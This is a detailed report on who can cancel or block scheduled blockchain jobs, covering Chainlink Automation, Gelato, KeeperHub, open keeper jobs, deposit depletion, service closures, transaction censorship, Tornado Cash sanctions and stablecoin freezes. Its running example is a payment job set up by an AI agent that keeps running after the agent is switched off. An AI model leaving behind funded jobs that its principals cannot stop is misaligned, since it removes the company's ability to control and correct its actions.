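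Short interruptions can miss a weekly job. Chainlink planned three for July 2026, before the closing date for version 2.1, lasting 4, 8 and 24 hours. Two fell on Wednesdays. The longest was due to start on Monday 27 July at 9:00 US Eastern time, several hours after that day's 09:00 UTC payment, and end on Tuesday.

The owner's remaining power is over the nodes. In Chainlink's code for version 2.3, only the owner can set the list of nodes that may sign reports and send transactions. The list must have at least four nodes, so the owner can't empty it, but it could replace every node with one of its own. It could then stop jobs, or sign a false report to start them early unless the contract checks the timing itself, as the Monday contract does.

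The owner is harder to identify. Chainlink's list of networks gives each registry's address but not its owner's. Anyone can get the owner's address by calling a function on the registry contract, but the address doesn't reveal who controls it. If it belongs to a multi-signature wallet, a contract that acts only when several keyholders approve, the wallet's code usually shows how many must sign. The most natural assumption is that Chainlink controls the owner's address, since Chainlink announced the pauses.

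Some services are more open about who can stop their contracts. DeFi Saver, which helps people manage loans on blockchains, says that a multi-signature wallet owns its contracts. According to DeFi Saver's *Pause Control*, the owner can stop a contract by destroying it, or switch back to an earlier version immediately. But since Ethereum restricted SELFDESTRUCT in 2024, destroying an existing contract there no longer removes its code. If DeFi Saver still relies on that instruction, switching versions is now the effective control on Ethereum.

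### Gelato, CRE and KeeperHub

Both Gelato and its customers could stop the customers' tasks. When Gelato replaced its older Automate service, it told customers to pause their old tasks by hand and withdraw their money from each blockchain separately. It also announced that from 1 December 2023 it would cancel idle tasks, meaning those that had not run for 120 days on main networks or 30 days on test networks.

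That rule would not have removed the Monday payment, which ran every seven days. It would have removed a task that ran twice a year, even if its owner still needed it. An expiry rule based on inactivity removes abandoned tasks that do nothing, but it misses the leftover jobs that cost a company money, because those keep running.

Gelato has a governance token, GEL, but in its guide it presents the expiry rule as the service's own decision and asks customers with concerns to get in touch. With Web3 Functions, which replaced Automate, Gelato could end any task by no longer running it on its machines.

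The address that owns a workflow on the Chainlink Runtime Environment can end the workflow's reports by deleting it. The receiver contract, which accepts the reports on the blockchain, can have its own owner. If the receiver checks the workflow's ID, as Chainlink advises, the receiver's owner could also block the workflow by changing the expected ID to one that doesn't exist.

The company might have the key for only the workflow or only the receiver. Suppose an employee deployed the receiver, and the agent later deployed the workflow from its own address. Even if the agent's key is gone, the employee can make the receiver reject the workflow's reports. If the agent deployed both and its key is gone, the company would have to ask Chainlink, whose nodes run the workflow, to stop it.

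KeeperHub is closer to an ordinary online subscription. The workflow is in a customer's account and runs on KeeperHub's machines, so the account holder can presumably switch it off without signing anything on a blockchain. KeeperHub can also stop running it. The company advertises round-the-clock human support, which a customer who had lost their password could contact for help.

Who can cancel a scheduled job on KeeperHub depends on whose account it is. If the company opened the account and connected its agent, the company can still log in after switching the agent off. If the agent opened the account with its own email address, the company may have to prove that the agent was acting on its behalf.

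Moving between services can also leave two copies of a job. KeeperHub recommends running a new workflow alongside the old Gelato task to compare them, then disabling the old task. A company that switched off its agent during the overlap would have to cancel each copy separately. For the Monday payment, the six-day test would stop the designer being paid twice, so the company might not notice the second copy.

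### Open jobs and built-in schedulers

An open job may have no registry where it can be cancelled, and nobody can make the keepers stop, because anyone can be a keeper. The only right to cancel is whatever the developer wrote into the contract. The same was true of the Ethereum Alarm Clock.

Keep3r adds a registry of keepers but leaves most of the control with the job's owner. The owner can end the job by letting its credit run out or, if the code allows it, by making the contract reject further calls, but can't instruct the keepers directly. If Keep3r's own contract stopped recognising keepers, every job that relies on that check would stop.

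On Flow and Hedera, cancelling a scheduled job means removing a call that the blockchain has already queued. In the self-renewing version of the Monday payment, each run schedules the next, so only one call is queued at any time. Removing that call would end all the remaining payments, unless someone called *pay* by hand and restarted the cycle.

An agent could also book calls in bulk. Hedera accepts calls up to about two months ahead, enough for eight Monday payments. If the agent booked eight separate calls, cancelling one would leave the other seven scheduled.

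Who can cancel a queued call depends on the blockchain's rules and on who scheduled it. When a contract schedules its own next run, the company may have to cancel it through that contract, and the agent's contract has no cancel function. Losing the agent's key doesn't cancel the call, because the call is already authorised.

### The Monday job in four versions

Each version starts on the Wednesday after the third payment. The agent is off, the payment contract holds 2.45 ETH, and a Chainlink job is still active.

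**The company holds the admin key.** When the agent registered the job, it named an address belonging to the company's finance team as the admin. The team looks up the job ID, cancels the job on Wednesday afternoon, and withdraws 4.9 LINK about ten minutes later. The keepers don't call *pay* on Monday, but the designer could still call it himself because the function is open to anyone.

**The agent's wallet holds the admin role, and the key survives.** An employee with a copy of the private key can cancel the job from any computer without restarting the agent, because the commands in Chainlink's guide accept the key directly. The agent's address needs a little ETH for gas, which anyone can send. The employee can withdraw the job's remaining funds directly to the company's own wallet.

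If the company wants to keep paying the designer but no longer wants an agent's key to control the job, in version 2.1 it could instead keep the job and change its admin. The current admin proposes a new address, and the new address has to accept, so a typing error can't send the role to an address that nobody controls.

In this version, every copy of the key works equally well, so a contractor who once had access to the agent's server could cancel the job and send the LINK to himself. The company should therefore cancel the job or transfer the role before starting slower work, such as investigating what else the agent did.

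The agent's wallet held the admin role, and an employee destroyed the only copy of its key by wiping the server on Wednesday. The company can still read all of the job's data, including its balance and admin address, but can't cancel the job.

The registry's owner could cancel the job at once. However, Chainlink's guide says that only the admin can cancel, and it gives no procedure for asking the owner to do so. Chainlink would also have to decide whether to believe the request. People usually prove that they control an address by signing a message with its key, but the company no longer has the key. It could show that its main wallet sent the agent's address its first ETH, but a customer who once paid a shop could show the same kind of record and ask Chainlink to cancel the shop's jobs.

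If Chainlink agreed, the Monday calls would stop, but the 4.9 LINK would stay in the registry, because only the admin can withdraw it. Without the admin key, the company also couldn't move the job to a newer registry, so the job would have been stuck on version 2.1, which was due to close on 31 July 2026.

**The admin is a contract with no way to cancel.** Suppose the agent's payment contract registered the job and named itself as admin. This is an easy mistake, because a developer may think the job belongs to the contract. The registrar rejects a blank admin address, but it doesn't check whether the admin can cancel the job. Apart from the registry's owner, only the payment contract could cancel it. But that contract's only function is *pay*, so nobody can make it call *cancelUpkeep*, not even someone who holds every key the agent ever had.

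A lost key might turn up in an old backup, but a missing function can't be added unless the contract is a proxy whose administrator can change its code. However, the company has better evidence to show the registry's owner than it would if the key were lost. If it still has the agent's key, it can sign a message from the address that the public record shows created the payment contract.

A contract can be a suitable admin. A multi-signature wallet, for example, is a contract that can call *cancelUpkeep* whenever enough of its keyholders agree. It is a better choice than one employee's address for a job that several people should be able to stop.

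### What "no central operator" covers

Chainlink's jobs have no central operator in the sense that its nodes have to agree before a job runs. But a single owner address controls the registry and can cancel jobs, pause all of them and choose the nodes. Describing the service as "decentralised" can obscure this control. Gelato also described itself as a decentralised network while announcing that it would cancel customers' idle tasks.

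The registry's owner has these powers only over the registry. It can't change the payment contract, take the 2.45 ETH or redirect the money to a different designer. It also can't prevent someone else from calling *pay*. The owner therefore can't help a company that wants its money back rather than just an end to the keepers' calls.

An open job fits the phrase much better, since it usually has no registry owner with these powers. That suits the designer, but it means a company that has lost a key has no owner to ask to cancel the job.

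| Service | Who can cancel a job | Who can pause everything | What a lost key means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink Automation | The job admin, after a delay; the registry's owner, at once | The registry's owner | Only the registry's owner can cancel, and the deposit is stuck |
| Gelato Web3 Functions | The customer; Gelato, by no longer running the task | Gelato | The customer had to rely on Gelato |
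| Chainlink Runtime Environment | The workflow's owner; the receiver's owner can reject its reports | Chainlink, whose nodes run the workflows | The receiver's owner can still block the job; otherwise only Chainlink can stop it |
| KeeperHub | The account holder; KeeperHub | KeeperHub | Access to the account matters more than any one key |
| Ethereum Alarm Clock and other open jobs | Whoever the contract's code allows | Nobody outside the contract | Nobody can cancel if the code required that key |
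| Keep3r | The job's owner, if the job contract allows it or by no longer supplying credit | Whoever controls the Keep3r contract, as far as its code allows | Keepers may continue while the credit lasts |
| Flow and Hedera | Whoever the blockchain's rules or the booking contract allow | No separate keeper service exists to pause | The queued call still goes ahead |

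## What happens when the money or the keepers run out

A company that cannot cancel the Monday job could wait for it to stop. Keepers charge for every run, and keeper networks close, so a job with no owner may stop on its own. How long that takes depends on how often the job runs, how much money it holds and which service runs it.

### How long a deposit lasts

Chainlink's nodes stop running a job when its balance falls below a minimum, so the number of runs a job has left is

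runs left = (balance − minimum balance) / cost per run

As an illustration, suppose a job holds 50 LINK, the minimum is 2 LINK and each run costs 0.1 LINK. The job has (50 − 2) / 0.1 = 480 runs left. The schedule then decides whether that is a short time or a very long one:

| Schedule | Time until 480 runs are used up |
|---|---|
| Hourly | 20 days |
| Daily | About 16 months |
| Weekly | About 9 years |
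| Monthly | 40 years |

Chainlink's *Managing Upkeeps* advises customers to hold three to five times the minimum balance. In the illustration, that is 6 to 10 LINK, enough for 40 to 80 runs. An hourly job would stop within four days, and a weekly job after nine to eighteen months. If a company's agents follow this advice, any jobs they leave behind will run for a limited time, but an agent can deposit as much as its wallet holds.

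The Monday job has far more LINK than it needs. After three payments, about 4.98 of its 5 LINK remain. If the minimum balance were 1 LINK, the rest would cover nearly 600 runs at the Polygon price of 0.0067 LINK, or more than 11 years of Mondays. But the payment contract has only enough ETH for 49 payments, so *pay* would fail from the fiftieth Monday. The registry also charges for failed calls, so if the nodes kept sending them, the job would keep spending its deposit.

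These estimates assume that prices stay the same. If gas became ten times as expensive and the minimum balance also rose tenfold, each run in the illustration would cost 1 LINK and the minimum would be 20 LINK. The job would run only 30 more times before its balance reached the minimum and the nodes stopped. If gas later returned to its old price, the minimum would fall back to 2 LINK, and the job would restart without anyone intervening, with enough LINK to pay for another 180 runs.

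A job that runs out of money is not cancelled. Its entry and remaining LINK stay in the registry, and the nodes can run it again once its balance is above the minimum.

### Top-ups and jobs that earn money

Customers can add LINK to a job through Chainlink's web app or by calling the registry's *addFunds* function with the job's ID. Chainlink states in its guide that only the admin can cancel a job and withdraw its money, but mentions no such limit on adding money. Anyone who knows the ID can therefore probably top up a job, although the guide does not confirm this.

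The designer would have a reason to pay for more runs. One LINK buys about 149 of them at the Polygon price, which is a small cost for someone who receives 0.05 ETH from each.

A more likely source of money is the company itself. Gelato's *Legacy Automate Migration Guide* recommended that customers set up an email alert for a low balance. An employee who gets one may add money without asking which tasks are using it, especially if running out of money has caused an outage before. A company could also have assigned another agent to keep its automations funded.

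Gelato's single balance made this harder to avoid. Suppose an account held 300 USDC, and each month the company's useful tasks spent 30 USDC and a leftover task spent 0.50 USDC. The balance would last almost ten months. The company would then refill it to keep the useful tasks running, and the leftover task would stay funded for as long as the company remained a Gelato customer, unless somebody found and cancelled it.

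Some jobs can also pay their own way. For a job that earns something each time it runs, the formula becomes

runs left = (balance − minimum balance) / (cost per run − income per run)

If the job in the illustration earned 0.06 LINK per run, it could run 1,200 times (48 / 0.04) instead of 480. If it earned 0.1 LINK or more per run, it would never use up its balance.

Gelato let a function pay for its own transaction from the money it handled. Chainlink's guide describes only deposits from a customer's wallet. A developer could probably write a contract that earns LINK and passes some of it to *addFunds*, if the registry accepts money from any address. The contract would also need a source of income, which the Monday job lacks. A fee on customers' deposits could provide it, but only until those customers left.

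### The closures of 2024 and 2026

A weekly job funded for nine years also needs a keeper network that lasts nine years. Gelato's and Chainlink's recent history suggests that the network may not last that long.

Gelato set 30 June 2024 as the closing date for Automate, and its *Guides* calls this the service's "end of life". KeeperHub later described Automate as already closed and pointed out that customers who had moved to Web3 Functions now had to move again. KeeperHub gives 31 March 2026 as the closing date for Web3 Functions, 21 months after Automate's.

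KeeperHub sells a replacement, so it benefits from a firm deadline. Its later page, *Gelato Functions*, states that Gelato has decommissioned the service and that anything still depending on it no longer works. *Integration of Chainlink CRE into Aave Robot*, a post on the governance forum of the lending service Aave, a Gelato customer, supports part of this account. It gives Gelato's withdrawal of its automation and Web3 Functions as the reason for moving to Chainlink.

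In May 2026, Gelato's *Supported Networks* still explained how customers create and cancel tasks, with no notice of closure. That is weak evidence that the service had survived, because the page also still described Web3 Functions as being in private beta. Web3 Functions probably closed, but the exact date comes only from a competitor.

Chainlink began an earlier round of closures in June 2024, when it stopped accepting new jobs on versions up to 2.0 and announced that existing jobs on those versions would stop running on 29 August. Its notice for 2026 nevertheless sets a closing date of 30 June 2026 for versions 1.x, followed by 31 July for version 2.1. The notice gives no reason for the second closing date for versions 1.x. Some jobs may have kept running after August 2024, despite the first announcement.

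Nothing clearly confirms the 2026 dates either. After both had passed, Chainlink's web app still showed a banner with the words "is being deprecated", which could mean that the service was closing or had already closed. The registry records the block in which each job last ran, so anyone with a job's ID can check whether the nodes have stopped running that job. Chainlink's notice gives no date for version 2.3, and jobs on that version may have lasted longer.

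Like Gelato and Chainlink, OpenZeppelin (2025) decided to leave the business. The company, known for its library of smart-contract code, announced that it would shut down its automation platform, Defender, on 1 July 2026 and concentrate on open-source tools that developers run for themselves. A job that moves from a hosted service to a company's own server becomes easier to stop, since the company can turn off the server.

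### What became of the jobs and the balances

In each closure, somebody had to act to keep a job going:

| Service | Announced closing date | Registered jobs | Unspent balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato Automate | 30 June 2024 | Customers recreated them by hand | Customers withdrew them separately on each blockchain |
| Chainlink Automation before v2.1 | 29 August 2024 | Admins migrated or cancelled them | Moved with a migrated job; on v1.0 and v1.1, admins cancelled and withdrew |
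| Gelato Web3 Functions | 31 March 2026, according to KeeperHub | Customers recreated them elsewhere | Unclear |
| Chainlink Automation v1.x and v2.1 | 30 June and 31 July 2026 | Customers set them up again on CRE | The admin cancels the job and withdraws |

To encourage customers to leave Automate early, Gelato charged fees on Automate tasks that were 50% higher than those on Web3 Functions from 1 January 2024. Customers' money sat in treasury contracts, which came in two versions, and Gelato told anyone unsure which version they had used to check both. The withdrawal function lets the caller choose the receiver, token and amount, but not whose balance to use, so it presumably pays out only the caller's own. If an agent had deposited the money and someone had since destroyed its key, the money would have stayed there.

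In Chainlink's 2024 move to a new registry, some customers' balances transferred automatically once the migration was complete, according to the company's *Migrate to v2.1*. Admins of jobs on versions 1.0 and 1.1 had to cancel the old job, withdraw the money and register a new one.

Moving to CRE takes more work because the customer has to deploy both a workflow and a receiver contract. A switched-off agent cannot deploy either, so a job that nobody else knows about is not migrated.

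Suppose the company had switched off its agent on Wednesday 3 June 2026, the Monday job was on version 2.1, and Chainlink kept to its dates. The keepers would have triggered eight more payments, the last on 27 July, totaling 0.4 ETH. The payment contract would still hold 2.05 ETH, enough for 41 more payments, but no keeper would call it.

The payments can still continue, because anyone can call *pay*. At 12 gwei per unit of gas, the designer would spend about 0.00072 ETH to receive 0.05 ETH. He could do this every Monday for the next 41 weeks with only a wallet and the contract's address.

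The outcome would be different if the agent had followed Chainlink's security advice and made *pay* accept calls only from the job's forwarder. Only Chainlink's nodes can start a call through the forwarder, so once they stopped, nobody could call *pay*. With no other function in the contract to change the permission, neither the designer nor the company could recover the 2.05 ETH. KeeperHub describes the same problem for Gelato's customers, whose contracts often accepted calls only from an address that Gelato controlled.

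A leftover job can also outlast the closure of its keeper service if a customer moves it to another one. KeeperHub advises customers to start by exporting their task list from Gelato and noting what each task does. A careful employee would find the leftover job at this step, but a hurried one might copy the whole list to the new service, giving the job a new keeper and a funded account.

### Open jobs and the one willing caller

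The Aave post describes "permissionless" automations, which any address may call. Aave could replace Gelato with Chainlink for these because the contracts did not depend on a particular sender. An open job also pays the caller, so it can keep running after a keeper stops, without anyone choosing a new one.

Li and Palanisamy (2020), in *EventWarden*, set out how far this goes. EventWarden is a design for a contract that holds a single transaction until some event occurs on the blockchain. The user puts the instructions, the money and a fee into a proxy contract, then announces it through a shared hub contract so that potential callers know about it. When the event occurs, the rest works like this:

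```
function eventVerify(block number, block data, proof):
    require the block data matches the blockchain's own record
    require the proof shows that the block contains the event
    require the event is the one the user chose
    release the stored transaction
    send the fee to whoever called this function
```

Li and Palanisamy prove that the stored transaction cannot go out before the event, because the contract checks the proof itself. They also prove that the transaction is guaranteed to go out if even one member of the network calls the contract after the event to earn the fee. They reason that anybody can build the proof and make the call, and nobody can intercept calls from every address.

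A caller motivated only by the fee will make the call only if the fee covers the gas. The user sets the fee in advance, but the price of gas changes. In tests, *eventVerify* used 175,674 units of gas, which cost about $0.51 at average prices for the first half of 2019. A fee of 0.0032 ETH would have left a profit of roughly 0.0003 ETH at the 2019 average of 16.7 gwei. At 100 gwei, the call would have cost nearly 0.018 ETH, and no caller would have made it for the fee alone.

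The sample code also has a deadline that is missing from the proof. It checks the block data with Solidity's *blockhash* function, which covers only the 256 most recent blocks. At one block every 12 seconds, the willing caller has about 51 minutes after the event to prove it to the contract. After that, nobody can, however high the fee.

A released transaction may also fail, since the sample code for calling another contract does not check whether the call succeeded. The guarantee is only that the transaction will be attempted.

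Li and Palanisamy ran the contracts only on Rinkeby, an Ethereum test network, and measured how much gas each step used. Because ether had no value there, the tests could not show whether strangers would take part in return for the fee.

The proxy contract has a *close* function that lets the user end the service and recover the ether. Calling it cost about $0.04 in 2019. For a job left behind by a shut-down agent, the user is the agent, so the company would need the agent's key to call *close*.

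An open version of the Monday job would pay callers from the same balance that pays the designer. With a fee of 0.001 ETH per run, the remaining 2.45 ETH would cover 48 payments instead of 49. At 60,000 units of gas, the fee would repay a caller as long as gas cost less than about 16.7 gwei per unit. Above that price, keepers would not make the call, and the job would wait until gas became cheaper or the designer made the call himself.

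Each call to the open job described earlier moves its due date forward seven days from the old due date. If nobody calls for ten weeks, the due date is ten weeks in the past, and keepers can call the contract ten times in a row. The designer would receive 0.5 ETH in one day, perhaps long after the company had decided that the job was dead. A limit on how often the contract can pay, like the six-day test in *pay*, prevents this.

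### Chainlink's change of December 2025

Chainlink accidentally let outsiders trigger the scheduling contract on its own time-based jobs from before 11 December 2025. Outsiders could also waste a scheduled run by supplying too little gas.

The new version accepts calls only from the job's own forwarder. This improved security, as Chainlink said, but it also made the job entirely dependent on Chainlink's nodes, so the scheduling contract stops when they do.

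The older contracts stayed as they were unless customers replaced them, which a switched-off agent would not have done. A leftover job from before the change may therefore still be able to run after the end of Chainlink's service, because an outsider can still trigger the scheduling contract on the right day, even if the target contract accepts calls only from that contract. The caller earns no fee, so the job would continue only if somebody wanted the result.

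The flaw could even have helped the company if it had lost the admin key. The company could in principle have called the old contract with too little gas each Monday, just before the keepers did, and used up the turn. It would have had to get its call in first every week, and it could not have stopped the designer from calling an unrestricted *pay* function directly.

### When too few callers come

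Li and Palanisamy's guarantee depends on a caller finding the fee worthwhile. On 12 March 2020, known in the industry as Black Thursday, most of the callers that MakerDAO relied on didn't show up. MakerDAO is a lending service on Ethereum that issues DAI, a token that tracks the dollar, against deposits of ether. When a borrower's ether lost too much value, MakerDAO's contracts auctioned it, and keepers bid DAI for it.

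The price of ether fell by more than a third that day, and the rush to trade drove up the price of gas. Many keepers' programs offered too little for gas, so their bids got stuck. Other keepers ran short of DAI. A few bidders realised they had no competition and won about $8 million of ether, by the usual estimate, with bids of zero. MakerDAO later had to create and sell new tokens to cover its losses.

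Most keepers failed to compete, even though they could have bought ether at a steep discount. A fee that attracts keepers on an ordinary day may not be enough when gas is expensive and they all have trouble at the same time.

The auctions still went through because each needed only one bidder, much as the EventWarden result would predict, but a fair price needed at least two. The Monday payment has a fixed amount and a fixed recipient, so a single caller is enough, and on a day like Black Thursday the designer would probably have been paid late. A leftover job that sold some of the company's tokens every month to the highest bidder, with no minimum price, could sell them for almost nothing if only one bidder came.

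## Whether a blockchain's operators can block a job

The designer can call *pay* himself after every keeper network has closed. His transaction, like a keeper's, still has to get into a block, and the people who assemble blocks could refuse it. If enough of them refused, the payments would stop no matter who called *pay*.

### Who fills a block

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds or so, and for each one the network picks a validator at random to propose it. The validator may choose the transactions itself, but most leave this to specialists. According to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), over 90% of validators have adopted MEV-Boost, software that lets them accept a ready-made block in return for payment. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe the process:

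1. Block builders collect transactions from the public pool and from customers who send them privately. Each builder assembles a block.
2. The builder sends its block to a relay, a go-between, with an offer to the validator.
3. The relay checks the block and tells the validator only who built it and how much it pays.
4. The validator picks an offer, usually the highest, and signs it without having seen the transactions.
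5. Other validators check that the block follows Ethereum's rules and vote for it.

A builder can leave a transaction out of a block, a relay can refuse to pass on blocks that contain it, and a validator can use only relays that refuse. Each refusal affects one block at a time, and someone else may produce the next block. The transaction stays out permanently only if the voting validators reject every block that includes it.

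The Monday payment would also be awkward to pick out. A Chainlink node addresses its transaction to the registry, which calls the forwarder, which calls *pay*. A builder that checked only the transaction's destination address would miss the payment contract, so it would have to simulate the whole transaction first. The same transaction may also carry other customers' jobs, and a builder can't remove one job from a signed transaction, so refusing the Monday payment would delay those jobs too.

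### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that makes payments harder to trace, and listed its contracts' addresses. Its developers had given up control of the contracts in 2020, so nobody could switch them off. The sanctions tested how Ethereum's operators would respond.

Miners competed to add blocks to Ethereum until that September. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that Ethermine, which had 22% of the mining power, produced about 203 blocks a day containing Tornado Cash transactions before the sanctions and about 21 afterward. The other large miners' counts fell by 50% to 65%, partly because fewer people were using the service, and no miner completely stopped including these transactions.

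After Ethereum switched to validators, at least 46% of all blocks between 15 September and 15 November 2022 came through parties that excluded Tornado Cash transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) puts the initial share above 80%, but counts only blocks from outside builders. These made up 58% of all blocks at the time, and 80% of 58% is about 46%, so the two results agree. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) gives 79% of all blocks, citing a tracking website. That figure is undated and probably comes from a time when more validators had adopted MEV-Boost.

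Wahrstätter and colleagues also measured how long transactions waited between reaching the researchers' computer and appearing in a block. In November 2022, Tornado Cash transactions waited 29.3 seconds on average, up from 15.8 seconds in August. Other transactions in the same blocks with similar gas prices waited 8.7 seconds.

Heimbach and colleagues found that every relay that had promised to comply with sanctions still let some sanctioned transactions through its filter. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) reports that when the Treasury updated its sanctions list on 8 November 2022, none of the complying relays adopted the new list promptly. Flashbots, the largest relay, had let no sanctioned transactions through until then, but it began accepting transactions that involved the newly listed addresses.

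### Why refusal by most operators is only a delay

If a share *p* of blocks comes from parties that refuse a transaction, and the parties change at random from block to block, the average extra wait is

extra wait = 12 seconds × p / (1 − p)

| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average extra wait |
|---|---|
| 46% | 10 seconds |
| 89% | A little over a minute and a half |
| 99% | About 20 minutes |
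| 99.99% | About 33 hours |

Wahrstätter and colleagues measured a gap of about 21 seconds in November 2022, which fits an excluding share of 63%. That share is plausible because adoption of MEV-Boost was growing during the two months they studied.

If 99.99% of blocks excluded the call, a payment due on Monday at 09:00 would reach the designer on Tuesday evening. The next Monday's call would come less than six days later, so it could fail the contract's own test and leave him waiting another week. He would still be paid eventually, but jobs with deadlines are more vulnerable. In the EventWarden design, a caller has only 256 blocks to prove that an event happened. The call would miss that deadline about 8% of the time if 99% of blocks excluded it, and 77% of the time if 99.9% did.

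Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no blockchain of Ethereum's type can prevent a transaction's permanent exclusion if more than half of its validators refuse it. The majority can decline to vote for any block that contains the transaction, and those blocks then drop out of the chain.

A few organisations can account for half of the validators. In late 2022, Lido, Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together proposed 55.8% of blocks. However, Lido is a pool whose validators belong to many separate operators, and all four had proposed at least some blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues, whose data run to December 2023, saw no effort to reject other people's blocks over the sanctions.

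### One builder was enough

On 17 August 2023, a federal district court in Texas ruled against Tornado Cash users who had sued the Treasury over the sanctions. The ruling strengthened the sanctions' effect. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions towards the end of that month.

The transactions kept going through. The ruling reduced the weekly share of blocks that contained them by about 0.18 percentage points, from about 1.4%, and the estimate is only weakly significant. When Brownworth and colleagues left out two firms, Titan Builder and Faith Builder, the drop was 0.79 points, most of the remaining builders' earlier share. Titan, which built 10.6% of blocks between February and December 2023, had included nearly all of the transactions that the others excluded.

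Brownworth and colleagues call this fragile, since Titan could also have reversed its decision. Their point is fair with respect to speed. If Titan had withdrawn, Tornado Cash users would have waited longer, because they would have depended on small builders and on validators who assemble their own blocks.

The sanctions reduced use of the service much more than they stopped its transactions from being processed. Weekly deposits and withdrawals fell 72% as the website went offline and some exchanges blocked customers. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that activity on three blockchains had not recovered by June 2025, after the sanctions had ended.

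Sanctions can't stop a leftover job by scaring off its users, because it has none. But it relies on keepers, and a keeper network run by a company with lawyers would probably stop running a sanctioned job long before most of Ethereum's builders excluded its transactions.

### The ruling on ownerless contracts

The users appealed, and on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and Judge Willett wrote for the court that the immutable contracts were not property because they were "not capable of being owned". More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in the ceremony that removed anyone's power to change the contracts, so nobody could exclude anyone else from using them. Willett added that the sanctions had also failed in practice, because the North Korean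 hackers they targeted could still withdraw their money.

The ruling would not seem to apply where an organisation keeps some control over its contracts, according to *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, by the law firm BCLP. *A Whirlwind of Change*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, notes that the court did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation.

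In a *Notice* (2025), the Treasury told the district court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It described the removal as discretionary, and the users objected that it could reverse the decision. In April the district court ruled for the users and barred the Treasury from enforcing the old designation.

The agent's payment contract counts as immutable, since nobody can change it or keep others from calling it. A stop function would have changed that. Sanctions were never a realistic way for a company to end one payment, because they require a government with a reason to act. Even the sanctions on Tornado Cash slowed its transactions by less than a minute.

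### The DAO fork

Ethereum's operators have once gone further and rewritten the result of a contract. On 17 June 2016, an attacker drained about 3.6 million ETH from The DAO, an investment fund. The operators rewrote the result 33 days later, on 20 July. They had that long only because The DAO's code held the ether for several weeks before the attacker could withdraw it.

Ethereum's developers had originally planned something closer to blocking a job, in which miners would refuse any transaction that touched The DAO's money. They dropped the plan after researchers noticed a flaw shortly before the change was due. An attacker could send miners transactions that did a great deal of computing and touched The DAO only at the end. Miners would have to run each one before they could tell to reject it, and the sender would owe no fee because a rejected transaction never enters a block. Any builder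 that filters transactions by simulating them is somewhat exposed to the same attack.

They chose a hard fork instead, a rule change that every operator has to install. Some refused and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Hu and Fangting cite the episode to show how disruptive it is to halt a single rogue contract. The attacker drained about 1.5 million times the company's 2.45 ETH. The owners of Parity's frozen wallets, which held over 500,000 ETH, could not get a second fork.

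### Chains with fewer operators

Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain generally cannot be frozen and transactions cannot be halted. This describes ether on Ethereum well, but the operators of several smaller chains have frozen accounts and halted transactions.

In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui has a little over a hundred validators. Within hours, enough of them were ignoring transactions from the thieves' addresses that about $160 million was frozen. A week later they voted to move the money to a wallet held for the victims, and a software update moved it without the thieves' signatures.

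Some other chains have halted entirely. BNB Smart Chain's validators halted it for several hours in October 2022 after an attacker created about $570 million of its currency. Berachain's validators did the same in November 2025 and recovered about $12 million. Flow, which runs scheduled calls itself, halted in December 2025 after an attacker made counterfeit tokens and took out about $3.9 million. Its developers first proposed undoing several hours of everybody's transactions, but firms that move money between blockchains objected that they would bear the losses. The developers restricted the affected accounts instead. No scheduled call on Flow could run during the halt, whoever had booked it.

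BNB Smart Chain also has a less visible control over transactions. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) explains that only approved builders may offer blocks to the chain's validators, who favour these blocks over the public pool because they earn a share of the builders' profits. A few firms therefore filter most transactions before a validator sees them.

On networks such as Base and Optimism, which settle their records on Ethereum, a single operator called the sequencer orders transactions. It can ignore a transaction immediately, without anyone else's agreement. The sender can bypass the sequencer by submitting the transaction through Ethereum, which forces its inclusion within about 12 hours on these two networks. After Sony's network Soneium blocked several tokens in January 2025, a user soon demonstrated this workaround. Keepers may not be set up to submit transactions this way, but the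 designer could do it himself if he knew how.

### Freezing the money

Asking a stablecoin's issuer to block an address is simpler than any of these measures. USDC and USDT, the two largest stablecoins, are smart contracts. Each has a list of addresses that cannot send the token, and only the issuer can add to that list.

After the Tornado Cash sanctions, Circle, the issuer of USDC, froze all the USDC in Tornado Cash's contracts, so depositors could no longer withdraw it. Between January and mid-November 2022, USDC's contract blocked 87 addresses and USDT's blocked 556, according to Wahrstätter and colleagues.

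Suppose the agent had paid the designer 150 USDC a week and the contract still held 7,350 USDC, enough for 49 payments. If Circle froze the contract's address, the keeper would still call *pay* on Monday and the code would run, but the transfer would fail. The payments could resume if Circle later lifted the freeze. With USDT, the company might recover its money, because the issuer, Tether, can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones.

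A leftover job is a much easier target for a freeze than a thief, who can often move the money first. The payment contract can't do that because its only function is *pay*. Persuading the issuer is harder, since Circle and Tether act mainly for courts and police, and the designer could tell either of them that the company owes him the money.

### Inclusion lists

Ethereum's developers regard the exclusion of transactions as a defect and plan to make it harder. Their main proposal is FOCIL (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, EIP-7805). *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (June 2026) still described it as a proposal, although developers had chosen it earlier that year for Hegotá, the upgrade planned after the next one.

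For each block, FOCIL would have 16 randomly chosen validators watch the public pool and each publish a list of waiting transactions. The builder would have to include every listed transaction that is valid and fits in the block, and the other validators would refuse to vote for a block that left one out.

One willing member among the 16 is enough to get the Monday payment included. If 89% of validators wanted to exclude it, the chance that all 16 members did would be 0.89¹⁶, or about 16%. The average extra wait would fall from 97 seconds to about two.

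The protection is incomplete because members may not bother to list a transaction, or may accept money to leave it out, and nobody punishes them for either. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a stricter version in which a builder may hold a transaction back for at most one block. Under either version, a majority of validators could still block a transaction by refusing to vote for it.

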